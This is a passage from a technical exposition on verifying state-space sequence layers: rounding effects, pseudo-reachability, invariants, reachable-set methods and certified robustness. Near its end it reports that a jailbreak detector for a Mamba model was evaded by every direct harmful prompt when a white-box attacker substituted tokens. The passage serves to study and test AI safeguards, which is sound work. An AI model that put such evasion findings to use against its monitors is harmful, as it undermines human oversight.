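A hidden state with d entries of b bits each can take at most 2^(bd) values. With no input or a constant input, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs, the sequence repeats. Running the layer for 2^(bd) steps therefore decides whether it ever reaches a target of any shape, and the program has to store only the current state and a step count. This works only if the code rounds the same way every time, which parallel sums on a GPU don't always do.

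For d = 16 and b = 16, the limit is 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take about 4 × 10⁶⁰ years. A program that watches for a repeated state can stop earlier, but it may still take too long. If rounding scattered the states at random, the first repeat would typically come after about 4 × 10³⁸ steps.

The structure of the matrix can make the search feasible. Suppose the state's 16 entries form eight rotation blocks and the code updates each block separately. Each block has 2³² possible states, so it repeats within 4.3 billion steps, and a computer can run all eight blocks that far. If the target is one exact state, you can then use remainders modulo the cycle lengths to check whether all the blocks reach their parts of it at the same step. A score that adds up entries from every block is harder to check, because the combined cycle can be as long as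 the least common multiple of the eight cycle lengths.

### One layer with two answers

The rotating example shows how rounding changes the answer. Suppose the code rounds both entries to one decimal place after every step.

| Step | Exact state | Rounded state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.540, 0.720) | (0.5, 0.7) |
| 2 | (−0.227, 0.778) | (−0.2, 0.7) |
| 3 | (−0.682, 0.257) | (−0.6, 0.2) |
| 9 | (−0.183, 0.342) | (−0.2, 0.2) |
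| 12 | (0.037, −0.280) | (0, −0.3) |
| 17 | (−0.167, −0.009) | (−0.2, 0.2) |

The rounded state at step 17 is the same as at step 9, so from then on the rounded orbit cycles through eight states. The exact orbit never reaches the line where the first entry is zero, but the rounded one lands on it at step 12 and every fourth step after that. The exact orbit enters the disc of radius 0.2 around the origin at step 16 and stays there, while the rounded one never gets closer to the origin than 0.28.

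With finer rounding, such differences occur at a smaller scale but do not disappear. When the unsolved six-dimensional layer runs in bfloat16 with the usual rounding (to nearest, ties to even), it certainly hits its hyperplane. Its state roughly halves at every step until it is as small as the format's smallest positive number, 2⁻¹³³. Rounding makes every entry zero within about 140 steps, and the zero state lies on the hyperplane.

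### Rounding to a fixed grid

*Reachability in Dynamical Systems with Rounding* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2020) studies orbits whose entries the computer rounds to multiples of a fixed number g. The entries can be arbitrarily large, so there are infinitely many possible states.

If no eigenvalue has absolute value 1, an algorithm can decide whether the rounded orbit reaches a given state. When a single entry has an eigenvalue λ with |λ| > 1 and a rounding error of at most Δ per step, it keeps growing in absolute value once it exceeds Δ/(|λ| − 1) in absolute value, so it never returns to an earlier value. When |λ| < 1, an entry that starts within Δ/(1 − |λ|) of zero stays within that distance. In both cases, a program only has to check finitely many rounded states.

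This takes polynomial memory, but possibly exponential time. Baier and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas the exact version can be solved in polynomial time. The extra difficulty comes from rounding, which lets a linear update compute logical operations. If x and y are 0 or 1, rounding (1 + x + y)/3 down gives "x and y", and rounding (1 + x + y)/2 down gives "x or y". With these operations, they build a layer that tries every combination of n true-or-false values in turn, so it may reach its target only after about 2ⁿ rounds. The construction needs 3,825 state entries for a formula with 10 variables and 20 logical operations, so the result doesn't show that a 16-entry layer is hard to check.

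A bounded region contains only finitely many grid points, so the same algorithm decides whether the rounded orbit enters a box or a ball. In exact arithmetic, no known algorithm does this for every box in four or more dimensions. Deciding whether the rounded orbit reaches a hyperplane or half-space remains as hard as the exact problem for whole-number matrices and states, because rounding leaves whole numbers unchanged. That difficulty concerns orbits that can grow, whereas the rounded orbit of a stable layer stays within a bounded region and eventually repeats, so running the layer until it repeats decides these targets too.

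The problem is unsolved for eigenvalues of absolute value 1. Even for a rotation of the plane with rounding to the nearest grid point, no known algorithm always decides whether the orbit reaches a given state. Every rounded rotation that Baier and colleagues tried eventually repeated, but nobody has proved that all of them do. For example, the rotation by 53.13 degrees without its shrinking factor, started at (5, 0) and rounded to whole numbers, returns to (5, 0) after 48 steps. On the way it reaches (−1, −6), which is 6.08 from the origin. The exact orbit never returns to (5, 0) and always stays at distance 5, so rounding makes the state exceed a length limit of 5.5 that it would never reach in exact arithmetic.

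### Floating-point numbers

A floating-point number consists of a few significant digits and an exponent, so its rounding error is proportional to its size. *Model Checking Linear Dynamical Systems under Floating-point Rounding* (Lefaucheux, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of digits but not the exponent.

If no entry of the matrix or starting state is negative, the digits eventually repeat and the exponents change by a fixed amount per cycle. Doubling the number 1 repeatedly with one decimal digit gives

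1, 2, 4, 8, 20, 40, 80, 200, …

From step 1 on, every three steps multiply the number by exactly 10, whereas three exact doublings would multiply it by 8. Lefaucheux and colleagues show how to compute where such a pattern starts and how long it is. An algorithm can therefore decide whether the orbit ever enters a region defined by polynomial inequalities. It can also decide more complex properties, such as "every visit to one region is followed by a visit to another". In exact arithmetic, non-negative matrices are no easier than others, and the Skolem and Positivity Problems remain open for them.

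Mamba and Mamba-2 layers fit this result under a repeated token if they start from zero, because flipping the sign of a state entry can make its input contribution non-negative. Most rotation blocks don't fit it because they have a negative matrix entry.

With negative entries, it is undecidable whether the rounded orbit reaches one exact state. The proof simulates a Minsky machine, storing a counter with value c as the number 10ᶜ. Multiplying by 10 adds one to the counter. To test whether a counter is zero, the layer has to compare two numbers, and rounding makes that possible. With one significant digit, compute (u + v) − u:

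- If u = 1000 and v = 10, the sum 1010 rounds to 1000, and subtracting u gives 0.
- If u = 10 and v = 1000, the sum again rounds to 1000, and subtracting u gives 990, which rounds to 1000.

The result is v if v is larger than u and 0 if it is smaller. In exact arithmetic it would always be v. When v is exactly ten times u, the result is 0.9v, so the layer then multiplies by 1.1 and rounds again to recover v.

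The simulation needs exponents of unlimited size. Bfloat16 has 8 exponent bits, so a counter stored this way can take only a few hundred values. Lefaucheux and colleagues note that limiting the exponent makes the system finite again. Their theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that works for every matrix while ignoring the exponent limit, but it doesn't make reachability undecidable for any deployed layer.

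### Allowing an error at every step

Instead of modelling one rounding rule, a checker can allow any small error. An ε-pseudo-orbit is a sequence of states in which each step may miss the correct result by up to ε:

‖h(n+1) − A h(n)‖ ≤ ε.

A rounded orbit is an ε-pseudo-orbit if its error at every step is at most ε. A target is pseudo-reachable if, for every positive ε, some ε-pseudo-orbit enters it. If the target is not pseudo-reachable, the layer is safe with enough precision. If the target is pseudo-reachable, safety cannot be proved from a bound on the size of the errors alone, however small the bound.

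D'Costa, Karimov and colleagues prove in *The Pseudo-Skolem Problem is Decidable* that pseudo-reachability can be decided in polynomial time for a single state. They also show that it is decidable in every dimension for a hyperplane, which is the Pseudo-Skolem Problem, and for a half-space. *The Pseudo-Reachability Problem for Diagonalisable Linear Dynamical Systems* (D'Costa, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) covers every target defined by polynomial inequalities, provided that the matrix is diagonalisable. It treats constant inputs separately because errors would also disturb the extra coordinate that is supposed to stay at 1.

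The algorithm in the second paper uses every position that the rotating parts come arbitrarily close to, rather than their exact angles, since small errors can make up the difference. The remaining conditions involve only real exponentials, which don't oscillate, so from some step on, either the target is always within reach of the errors or, for a small enough ε, it never is. In the second case, the algorithm computes that step and a suitable ε, then checks the earlier steps one by one.

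### What a margin gains and loses

Bacik and colleagues observe that robust versions are typically easier because small disturbances smooth out the delicate number theory. For a single block of the matrix, the first paper by D'Costa and colleagues describes exactly which states are pseudo-reachable:

| Absolute value of the block's eigenvalues | Pseudo-reachable states |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The orbit and the origin |
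| Exactly 1 | Every state |
| Above 1, from a non-zero start | The orbit only |

If a stable layer has no input, its state approaches the origin, so every hyperplane through the origin is pseudo-reachable. This includes the hyperplane of the unsolved six-dimensional layer and the line where the first entry of the rotating example's state is zero, even though a short argument with remainders proves that the exact orbit never reaches that line. A check with a margin therefore always finishes on such cases, but it fails to certify some layers that are safe in exact arithmetic.

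This is a good tradeoff for most purposes, because in the refused cases the exact answer depends on arbitrarily small distances, and the running code may reach the target, as the rounded rotating example shows.

Errors have a larger effect in undamped layers such as LinOSS-IMEX. If each error pushes the state of a rotation outwards by 0.001, the state's length grows from 1 to 2 in 1,000 steps. With enough steps, errors of any size can take the state anywhere, so no margin gives a proof for all time. A proof for a limited run is still possible, because n errors of size ε move the state of a rotation by at most nε, which is 0.1 for a million steps with errors of 10⁻⁷.

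### A margin for the rotating example

In a stable layer, old errors shrink with the state. If ‖Aⁿ‖ ≤ Cρⁿ with ρ below 1, errors of size ε can move the state by at most

Cε(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = Cε/(1 − ρ).

A checker can enlarge the target by this distance and then use the bounded-run method for stable layers. Tracking a set of possible states often gives a tighter bound.

In the rotating example, C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, so the total error is at most 10ε. Let the target again be every state whose second entry is at least 0.8. The state comes closest at step 2, where its second entry is 0.7776, leaving a margin of 0.0224. By then, the errors add up to at most ε + 0.9ε = 1.9ε, so step 2 is safe if ε is at most 0.0117. Step 1 is then safe too, since its margin is 0.08. From step 3 on, the state's length plus the accumulated error stays below 0.77. The layer is therefore safe at every step if the error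 added at each step is at most 0.0117.

When the layer runs in bfloat16, all the numbers involved are at most 1, so each rounding changes a result by at most 2⁻⁹, or about 0.002. Computing one entry takes two products and a sum, and rounding all three changes the entry by at most 0.0059. The error vector for both entries therefore has length at most 0.0083. Storing 0.54 and 0.72 in bfloat16 adds at most 0.0016, which brings the total to 0.0099. This is below the limit, so the running layer never enters the target for any rounding errors within these bounds.

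The same calculation fails for a growing state because floating-point errors are proportional to the state's size, so no fixed ε covers them all.

### When the tolerance is fixed in advance

The algorithms for pseudo-reachability decide whether there is *some* safe error tolerance ε. A checker usually knows the size of the rounding errors and needs to decide whether that particular ε is safe. This is the free-input problem with the errors as inputs, and it is harder than deciding whether a safe tolerance exists.

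The second paper by D'Costa and colleagues shows why. Suppose a score with weights c consists of rotating terms that shrink by a factor r per step. By step n, errors of size ε can lower the score by at most

‖c‖ε(1 + r + … + rⁿ⁻¹) = ‖c‖ε(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

If ε = (1 − r)/‖c‖, this equals 1 − rⁿ. The score can then fall to −1 at step n exactly when the rotating terms plus rⁿ are at most zero. The proof chooses the rotating terms so that this sum is a scaled square of a given sequence. The sum is then at most zero only where the sequence is zero. An algorithm for every fixed ε would therefore solve the Skolem Problem for sequences with one real root and several complex pairs of equal absolute value. No known method covers all such sequences.

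The hardness in this construction depends on ε having one critical value. If ε is slightly smaller, the errors can lower the score by at most some number below 1, and a bounded run decides the question. If ε is slightly larger, the score eventually reaches −1. Someone who can choose a tolerance slightly above the true rounding error can usually avoid this value.

A margin also doesn't help with every question. Karimov and colleagues consider whether, for every ε > 0, some ε-pseudo-orbit stays in a half-space forever. If the half-space includes its boundary, this holds if and only if the exact orbit stays there, so the question is as hard as the Positivity Problem. Safety requires the stronger condition that, for some ε > 0, *all* ε-pseudo-orbits stay inside.

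### An uncertain starting state

Errors can also be limited to the starting state, for example when a checker knows the state after a prompt to only a few digits. *On Robustness for the Skolem, Positivity and Ultimate Positivity Problems* (Akshay, Bazille and colleagues, 2022) studies the exact orbits of all starting states in a ball around a given one.

They prove that an algorithm can always decide whether *some* ball around the starting state is safe when the unsafe region is a hyperplane or a half-space. Again, borderline cases count as unsafe. In the rotating example, the exact orbit from (1, 0) never reaches the line where the first entry is zero, but turning the starting state by 1.14 degrees makes it reach the line at step 22. Arbitrarily small turns make it reach the line at some later step, so no ball around (1, 0) is safe. The earlier score that swings between −50 and 50 in the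 long run behaves similarly when its safety limit is exactly 50, because a slightly larger start makes it swing past 50 infinitely often.

A given ball is harder. If its radius is r, the score c·Aⁿh can change by up to r‖cAⁿ‖ at step n, so all the starting states are safe exactly when

c·Aⁿh ≥ r‖cAⁿ‖ for every n.

Squaring both sides turns this into a question about another linear recurrence sequence, usually of higher order. *Robust Positivity Problems for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2023) uses this to show that the question is decidable up to order 4, and up to order 5 if no root repeats. An algorithm for all order-5 sequences would also compute approximation types that number theorists don't know how to compute. For a single starting state, the same barrier first appears at order 6, so adding a fixed margin can make a problem harder. A box of starting states avoids the squaring because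 the lowest score occurs at a corner. Each corner gives an ordinary Positivity Problem, but a box in 16 dimensions has 65,536 corners to check.

For hyperplanes, Akshay and colleagues found the same number-theoretic barrier at order 6, the first such barrier for any version of the Skolem Problem. The ball of states they consider includes some with transcendental entries, which p-adic methods can't handle. Their proof needs the ball's centre to have irrational entries, so it doesn't apply directly to a ball around a stored state.

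| Where the errors occur | Is some tolerance safe? | Is a given tolerance safe? |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | Decidable for hyperplanes and half-spaces, and for all polynomial regions if the matrix is diagonalisable | At least as hard as unsolved cases of the Skolem Problem |
| Only in the starting state | Decidable for hyperplanes and half-spaces | An algorithm would compute approximation types |

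### Noise that fades

When the largest terms of a score rotate and the others decay faster, the smaller terms act like fading noise on the rotation. *Model Checking for Noisy Toric Words* (Vahanwala, 2026) studies how such noise can affect a monitor that records, for example, whether the score is positive, negative or zero at each step.

The main condition is that a point on a boundary between the monitor's regions never lands on any boundary again. If this and some technical conditions hold, fading noise doesn't affect which finite patterns occur infinitely often in the record. An algorithm can then decide complex properties of the signs, such as whether every positive score is followed by a negative one within ten steps. The result covers scores with one real dominant root or two dominant roots, some with three, and all scores of order at most 4. It also allows two complex dominant roots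 to repeat, which earlier work did not. For two or three dominant roots, the method relies on Baker's theorem, so it doesn't extend to the unsolved cases with four.

Without the boundary condition, even tiny noise can keep changing which steps the monitor flags, forever. Suppose the state rotates by 53.13 degrees per step, and the monitor flags angles from 0 up to, but not including, 53.13 degrees. In exact arithmetic it never flags two steps in a row, since each rotation takes a flagged state out of the flagged arc. But if the state is at −0.01 degrees and noise moves the reading to just above 0, the monitor flags this step and also the next, when the true angle is 53.12 degrees. Vahanwala proves that for some starting angles this can happen infinitely often, no matter how quickly the noise fades. If an alarm sounds after two flags in a row, someone who ignores the noise would wrongly conclude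 that it never sounds.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary floating-point rounding of a rotating state. The absolute error shrinks as the state shrinks, but each step introduces an angle error of about the same size, and these errors can build up.

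## Proving safety with invariants and reachable sets

In the margin argument for the rotating example, we followed one state and allowed for a small ball of errors around it. More generally, we can prove a layer safe by finding any set that contains every state the layer can reach and does not overlap the target. This works even when no algorithm is known for the general problem.

### Three conditions

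A set I proves that the orbits of h → Ah avoid a target if it meets three conditions:

- I contains every starting state.
- If a state s is in I, then As is in I too.
- No state in I is in the target.

A set I that meets the first two conditions is an inductive invariant. They keep every orbit inside I forever, and the third condition keeps I away from the target. Karimov and colleagues point out that the whole space and the orbit itself are always invariants, but neither helps. The whole space contains the target, and checking whether the orbit misses the target is the original problem. A useful invariant has to be simple enough that we can check whether it misses the target.

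If the layer also receives unknown inputs, the second condition must hold for every allowed input. In a selective layer, the same set must work for every token's matrix.

### Ellipsoids from Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function is a measure of the state that never increases from one step to the next. For linear systems the usual choice is

V(s) = sᵀPs,

where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive for every non-zero s. The states with V(s) ≤ r form an ellipsoid, and if V never increases, this ellipsoid is an invariant. Every stable matrix has such a P, and solving the linear equations AᵀPA − P = −I gives one.

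The stable matrix [[0.5, 10], [0, 0.5]] can lengthen a state before shrinking it, but V(s) = s₁² + 200s₂² never increases under it. An orbit from (0, 1) starts with V = 200, so its first entry never exceeds √200, or about 14.1. The largest value that entry reaches is 10. The ellipsoid V(s) ≤ 200 therefore proves that the first entry stays below a limit of 15, but it can't prove that the entry stays below a limit of 12, even though it does.

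Selective layers are harder to prove safe, because alternating between two stable matrices can make the state grow. For example, alternating the matrix above with its transpose can multiply the state by about 100 every two steps. *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness* (2026) describes this danger and proves that bounded inputs give bounded outputs in selective models such as Mamba. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (2025) also proves a stability result for Mamba, but stability alone doesn't show that the state avoids a particular region.

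### A box of starting states

Suppose the rotating example may start anywhere in the box [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1], and the target is every state whose first coordinate is at most −0.8. No ellipsoid centred on the origin can prove safety. It must contain the starting state (1.1, 0), so by symmetry it also contains (−1.1, 0), which is in the target.

Instead, we can compute the reachable set at each step, meaning all the states that the layer can be in at that step. The starting box is a zonotope, a centre plus any combination of fixed vectors, called generators, with coefficients between −1 and 1. Multiplying the centre and the generators by A gives the next reachable set exactly. At step 3 the centre is (−0.6823, 0.2566) and the generators are (−0.0682, 0.0257) and (−0.0257, −0.0682). The lowest first coordinate is therefore

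−0.6823 − 0.0682 − 0.0257 = −0.7762.

The last column of the table shows what happens if a program encloses the set in a new upright box after every step.

| Step | Lowest first coordinate, exact | Lowest first coordinate, new box each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| 2 | −0.327 | −0.386 |
| 3 | −0.776 | −0.882 |
| 4 | −0.644 | −0.805 |

The longest starting state has length √1.22, about 1.105, and each step shrinks the length by a tenth. From step 4 on, the length stays below 0.725, so the first coordinate can't reach −0.8. Every starting state in the box is safe.

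The squares at steps 0 to 3, together with the disc of radius 0.725 around the origin, form an invariant. Each square moves to the next, the last one moves into the disc, and the disc moves into itself. A single polytope, the smallest convex region containing the squares at steps 0 to 5, is also an invariant because it contains the square at step 6, which one can confirm by testing that square's four corners. The lowest first coordinate in the polytope is again −0.776.

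If an unknown input of length at most 0.002 is added at every step, the earlier error bound for this matrix shows that the inputs move the state by at most ten times that length, or 0.02 in total. The first coordinate at step 3 is then at least −0.7962, and the state's length stays below 0.745 from step 4 on, so the proof still holds. It also holds for inputs of length up to 0.0075 if the bound at step 3 counts only the three inputs that have acted by then.

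If the limit is −0.77 instead of −0.8, the layer is unsafe even without input. From the corner (1.1, 0.1), the state moves to (0.522, 0.846), then (−0.327, 0.833), then (−0.776, 0.214), which is in the target. A test from the centre of the box would miss this, because the first coordinate of that orbit never goes below −0.682.

### Why boxes can raise false alarms

The upright boxes in the table reach −0.882 at step 3, although no real state goes below −0.776. A tilted square needs a larger upright box around it, and the next step treats the added corners as real states. This is the wrapping effect. For a rotation by θ with shrinking factor r, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give the growth of the boxes per step as

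r(|cos θ| + |sin θ|).

In the rotating example, this factor is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26, so the boxes grow by 26 per cent per step while the real set shrinks by 10 per cent. By step 10, the box extends about 1.01 on either side of its centre, while the real set extends less than 0.05.

A disc doesn't have this problem because a rotation leaves its shape unchanged. The smallest disc around the starting box has radius 0.141. At step 3, the disc's lowest first coordinate is −0.785, which is above the limit of −0.8 and therefore still enough to prove safety.

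Zonotopes avoid wrapping too, but each unknown input adds generators. Programs usually merge some of them to limit memory, which makes the set larger again.

### When a polynomial invariant exists

A semialgebraic set is one defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, such as a disc, a polytope or a finite union of these. Karimov and colleagues report that, for any matrix and starting state with rational entries and any semialgebraic target, an algorithm can decide whether there is a semialgebraic invariant that avoids the target. If there is one, the algorithm constructs it.

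The result extends to o-minimal sets. These belong to families larger than the semialgebraic sets, some of which also allow the exponential function, but every set of real numbers in such a family is still a finite union of points and intervals. Using o-minimal invariants does not prove any more cases safe, because whenever one avoids the target, some semialgebraic invariant does too.

If the algorithm finds that no such invariant exists, the orbit may still be safe. This is because there is a shrinking family of invariants, and Karimov and colleagues explain that any semialgebraic invariant contains some member of this family, except for finitely many points from the beginning of the orbit.

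For the rotating example, the family consists essentially of smaller and smaller discs around the origin with the centre removed. All of them cross the line where the first coordinate is zero, so no semialgebraic invariant can prove that the orbit misses this line, although an argument using remainders modulo 5 does prove it. The unsolved six-dimensional layer has the same difficulty. Each member of its family is connected and contains points with positive and negative scores, so it crosses the hyperplane.

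Bacik and colleagues sort nearly all known proofs for the Skolem and Positivity Problems by three kinds of certificate: bounds on how close terms can come to cancelling, remainders, and semialgebraic invariants. Someone who finds no invariant can still try the other two.

### Large linear systems

A check of a single score doesn't need the whole reachable set. Since

c·Aⁿh = ((Aᵀ)ⁿc)·h,

a program can follow the vector w(n) = (Aᵀ)ⁿc instead. For a box of starting states with centre m and half-widths r₁, …, r_d, the lowest score at step n is

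w(n)·m − |w₁(n)|r₁ − … − |w_d(n)|r_d.

In the box example, c = (1, 0) and w(3) = (−0.6823, −0.2566), which gives −0.7762 again. Both entries are negative, so the lowest value comes from the corner where both starting coordinates are largest. So w(n) also shows which starting state causes a violation.

Bak (2018), in *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster*, applied this idea to differential equations using the tool Hylaa. If the starting states span *i* dimensions and the unsafe condition depends on *o* weighted sums of the state, Hylaa needs only min(*i*, *o*) simulations. In a space-station model with 273 uncertain starting values, the safety condition depended on one weighted sum, so one simulation was enough.

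Bak tested nine systems with 10 to 10,922 dimensions. Checking the largest took 24 hours in 2017 and 3.4 seconds in 2018. That system's matrix is mostly zeros, so Hylaa could also approximate each simulation closely in 63 dimensions. A diagonal state-space layer doesn't need this approximation, because each step multiplies each entry of w(n) by one number.

These checks cover multiples of a fixed time step up to a time limit. They are also numerical, and Bak notes a small chance that an inaccuracy hides a violation. A proof for all time needs an argument for the later steps, such as the length bound in the box example.

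Tool developers compare their programs on such systems in an annual competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) lists two entrants, CORA and JuliaReach, and eight benchmark problems. One of its benchmarks, which models heat in three dimensions, comes in sizes from 125 to one million state dimensions. So the number of dimensions need not be the main obstacle for linear systems with suitable structure. In neural networks, the harder part is usually the nonlinear functions and the matrices that change with the input.

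### An invariant for Mamba under any input

The simplest invariant for Mamba applies to each entry of the state separately. With the published zero-order hold rule, the update has the form

new state = a × old state + (1 − a) × c,

where a lies between 0 and 1, and both a and c depend on the input. The new value always lies between the old value and c. If c stays between −M and M for every possible input and the state starts in that interval, it never leaves.

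This holds for every input sequence of any length. When tokens can be chosen freely, whether the state of such a layer can land exactly on a given hyperplane is undecidable in general, but any threshold above M is provably safe. Humphries and Midgley (2026) compute M for trained models in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. Each block begins with a normalisation that confines its input to a bounded set, and they propagate that set through the block with interval arithmetic.

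The input term in the released Mamba code widens the interval by a factor of up to x/(1 − e⁻ˣ), where x is the largest product of decay rate and step size. For x = 0.1 the factor is 1.051, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. Bounding the interval for this code therefore requires an upper bound on the step size.

Humphries and Midgley then bound how far a small change in the input can move the state at any sequence length. They tested the bound on two small models, each with two Mamba blocks of width 64, trained on one day of stock-market orders. For a whole block, the bound was between 306,000 and 3.23 million times the largest change their attacks produced. Most of the excess comes from the bound covering every possible input. A bound around one known input was at most 12.7 times what the attacks produced.

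### Text of any length before a document

Xie and Alanwar studied small film-review classifiers with two recurrent layers of width 64. They asked whether changing words in a document, and in text placed before it, could alter the predicted label. Their certificates cover repeated copies of a passage, where each copy can be changed differently.

A one-dimensional example shows why covering every length is difficult. Suppose each step multiplies the state by a number between 0.85 and 0.95, then adds a number between 0.09 and 0.11. In the long run the state settles into the interval from 0.6 to 2.2. This interval is invariant, but it doesn't contain the starting state, 0, so a proof for every length has to use the wider interval from 0 to 2.2.

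The same distinction made a large difference for the real classifiers with non-negative diagonal matrices, which include Mamba. When every embedding could change by 10⁻⁸, the certificate for an infinitely long context covered 84 to 93.5 per cent of documents, while the certificate for every number of copies covered at most 0.5 per cent.

Including the second certificate in the training objective helped. Xie and Alanwar also limited how long the state retained information. A simple gated model based on minGRU then reached 83.7 per cent accuracy, and for 72.2 per cent of documents the certificate covered synonym substitutions with every number of copies. Mamba was less reliable, and two of its three training runs fell below 78 per cent accuracy.

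The trained Mamba models had certificates on 85.5 per cent of documents when the context repeated one neutral token, but on none when the context could combine tokens freely from a set of 8 or 64.

The shape of the sets mattered most in models with rotating states. Using axis-aligned boxes typically overestimated the effect of a change by a factor of about 10⁶⁵, even without any added context. When discs were used instead, the same models had certificates for infinite contexts on 89 and 93.5 per cent of documents.

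Older recurrent networks, such as LSTMs and GRUs, also feed their state through nonlinear gates. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM whose true states stay close together, but whose boxes settle at a width of at least 0.94 however small the input error is. CROWN, a method that tracks linear relations between values, gave useful bounds on trained gated models when a change occurred 64 tokens before the end, a distance at which boxes gave no certificate. Each CROWN bound took 160 to 181 seconds to compute.

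### A certified classifier and a jailbreak detector

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, verified a linear classifier of toxic comments that has eight state entries and reads up to 64 tokens. A training penalty pushed the absolute values in each row of A to add up to less than 1. The penalty raised the certified share of correctly classified comments from 41 to 59 per cent when each embedding coordinate could change by 0.0001.

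Thapliyal argues that certification for long sequences is impossible without this condition on the rows. The rotating example is a counterexample. Its row sums are 1.26, yet its reachable sets shrink and the proof above covers every step. The argument relies on boxes giving exact bounds for every linear system, but in the rotating example the boxes grow even though the true sets shrink.

### Common errors in reporting a check

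When an enclosing set touches the target, the result is "unknown" until someone finds a starting state and inputs that reach the target. In the box example, upright boxes touch the target for both limits, −0.8 and −0.77. The result for −0.8 is a false alarm, but the state can reach the target for −0.77, as running the layer from (1.1, 0.1) confirms. After a false alarm, the next step is to try a tighter set.

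The opposite error is to claim that the state never reaches the unsafe region after checking only a bounded number of steps. The earlier overflow example passes a test of 100,000 steps but fails later. A proof about the infinite limit can also mislead, since Xie and Alanwar's infinite-context certificate covers no finite context. A full statement for the box example is "In exact arithmetic, from every start in the box and with inputs of length at most 0.002, the first coordinate stays above −0.8 at every step."

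That statement should specify the arithmetic used. Humphries and Midgley estimate that, for an input change of one millionth, 32-bit rounding errors could exceed the certified movement in 49 per cent of the state entries in one block and 61 per cent in the other.

A proof for one layer doesn't automatically extend to the whole model. Humphries and Midgley's bounds each cover a single block, starting after its normalisation. That normalisation magnified small changes by at most 3.9 times on real inputs, but by about 653 times on a constant input. A proof for every input to the whole model would have to allow for the larger factor. Thapliyal's proof covers the eight-entry classifier, but the jailbreak detector in the same paper is a separate nonlinear network with 54,049 parameters. It reads token embeddings from a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, and the evidence for the detector is experimental.

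Finally, the certified region may not capture the harm. Thapliyal's certificate applies to changes of up to 0.0001 per embedding coordinate, which is less than the average change from a typing error, so it doesn't cover ordinary edits. Every direct harmful prompt in the test evaded the jailbreak detector when an attacker with access to its weights could replace whole tokens. The certified property can also leave out something the user needs. Xie and Alanwar's certified models with limited memory kept no detectable trace of a document after 4,096 neutral words, but did not violate their certificates.
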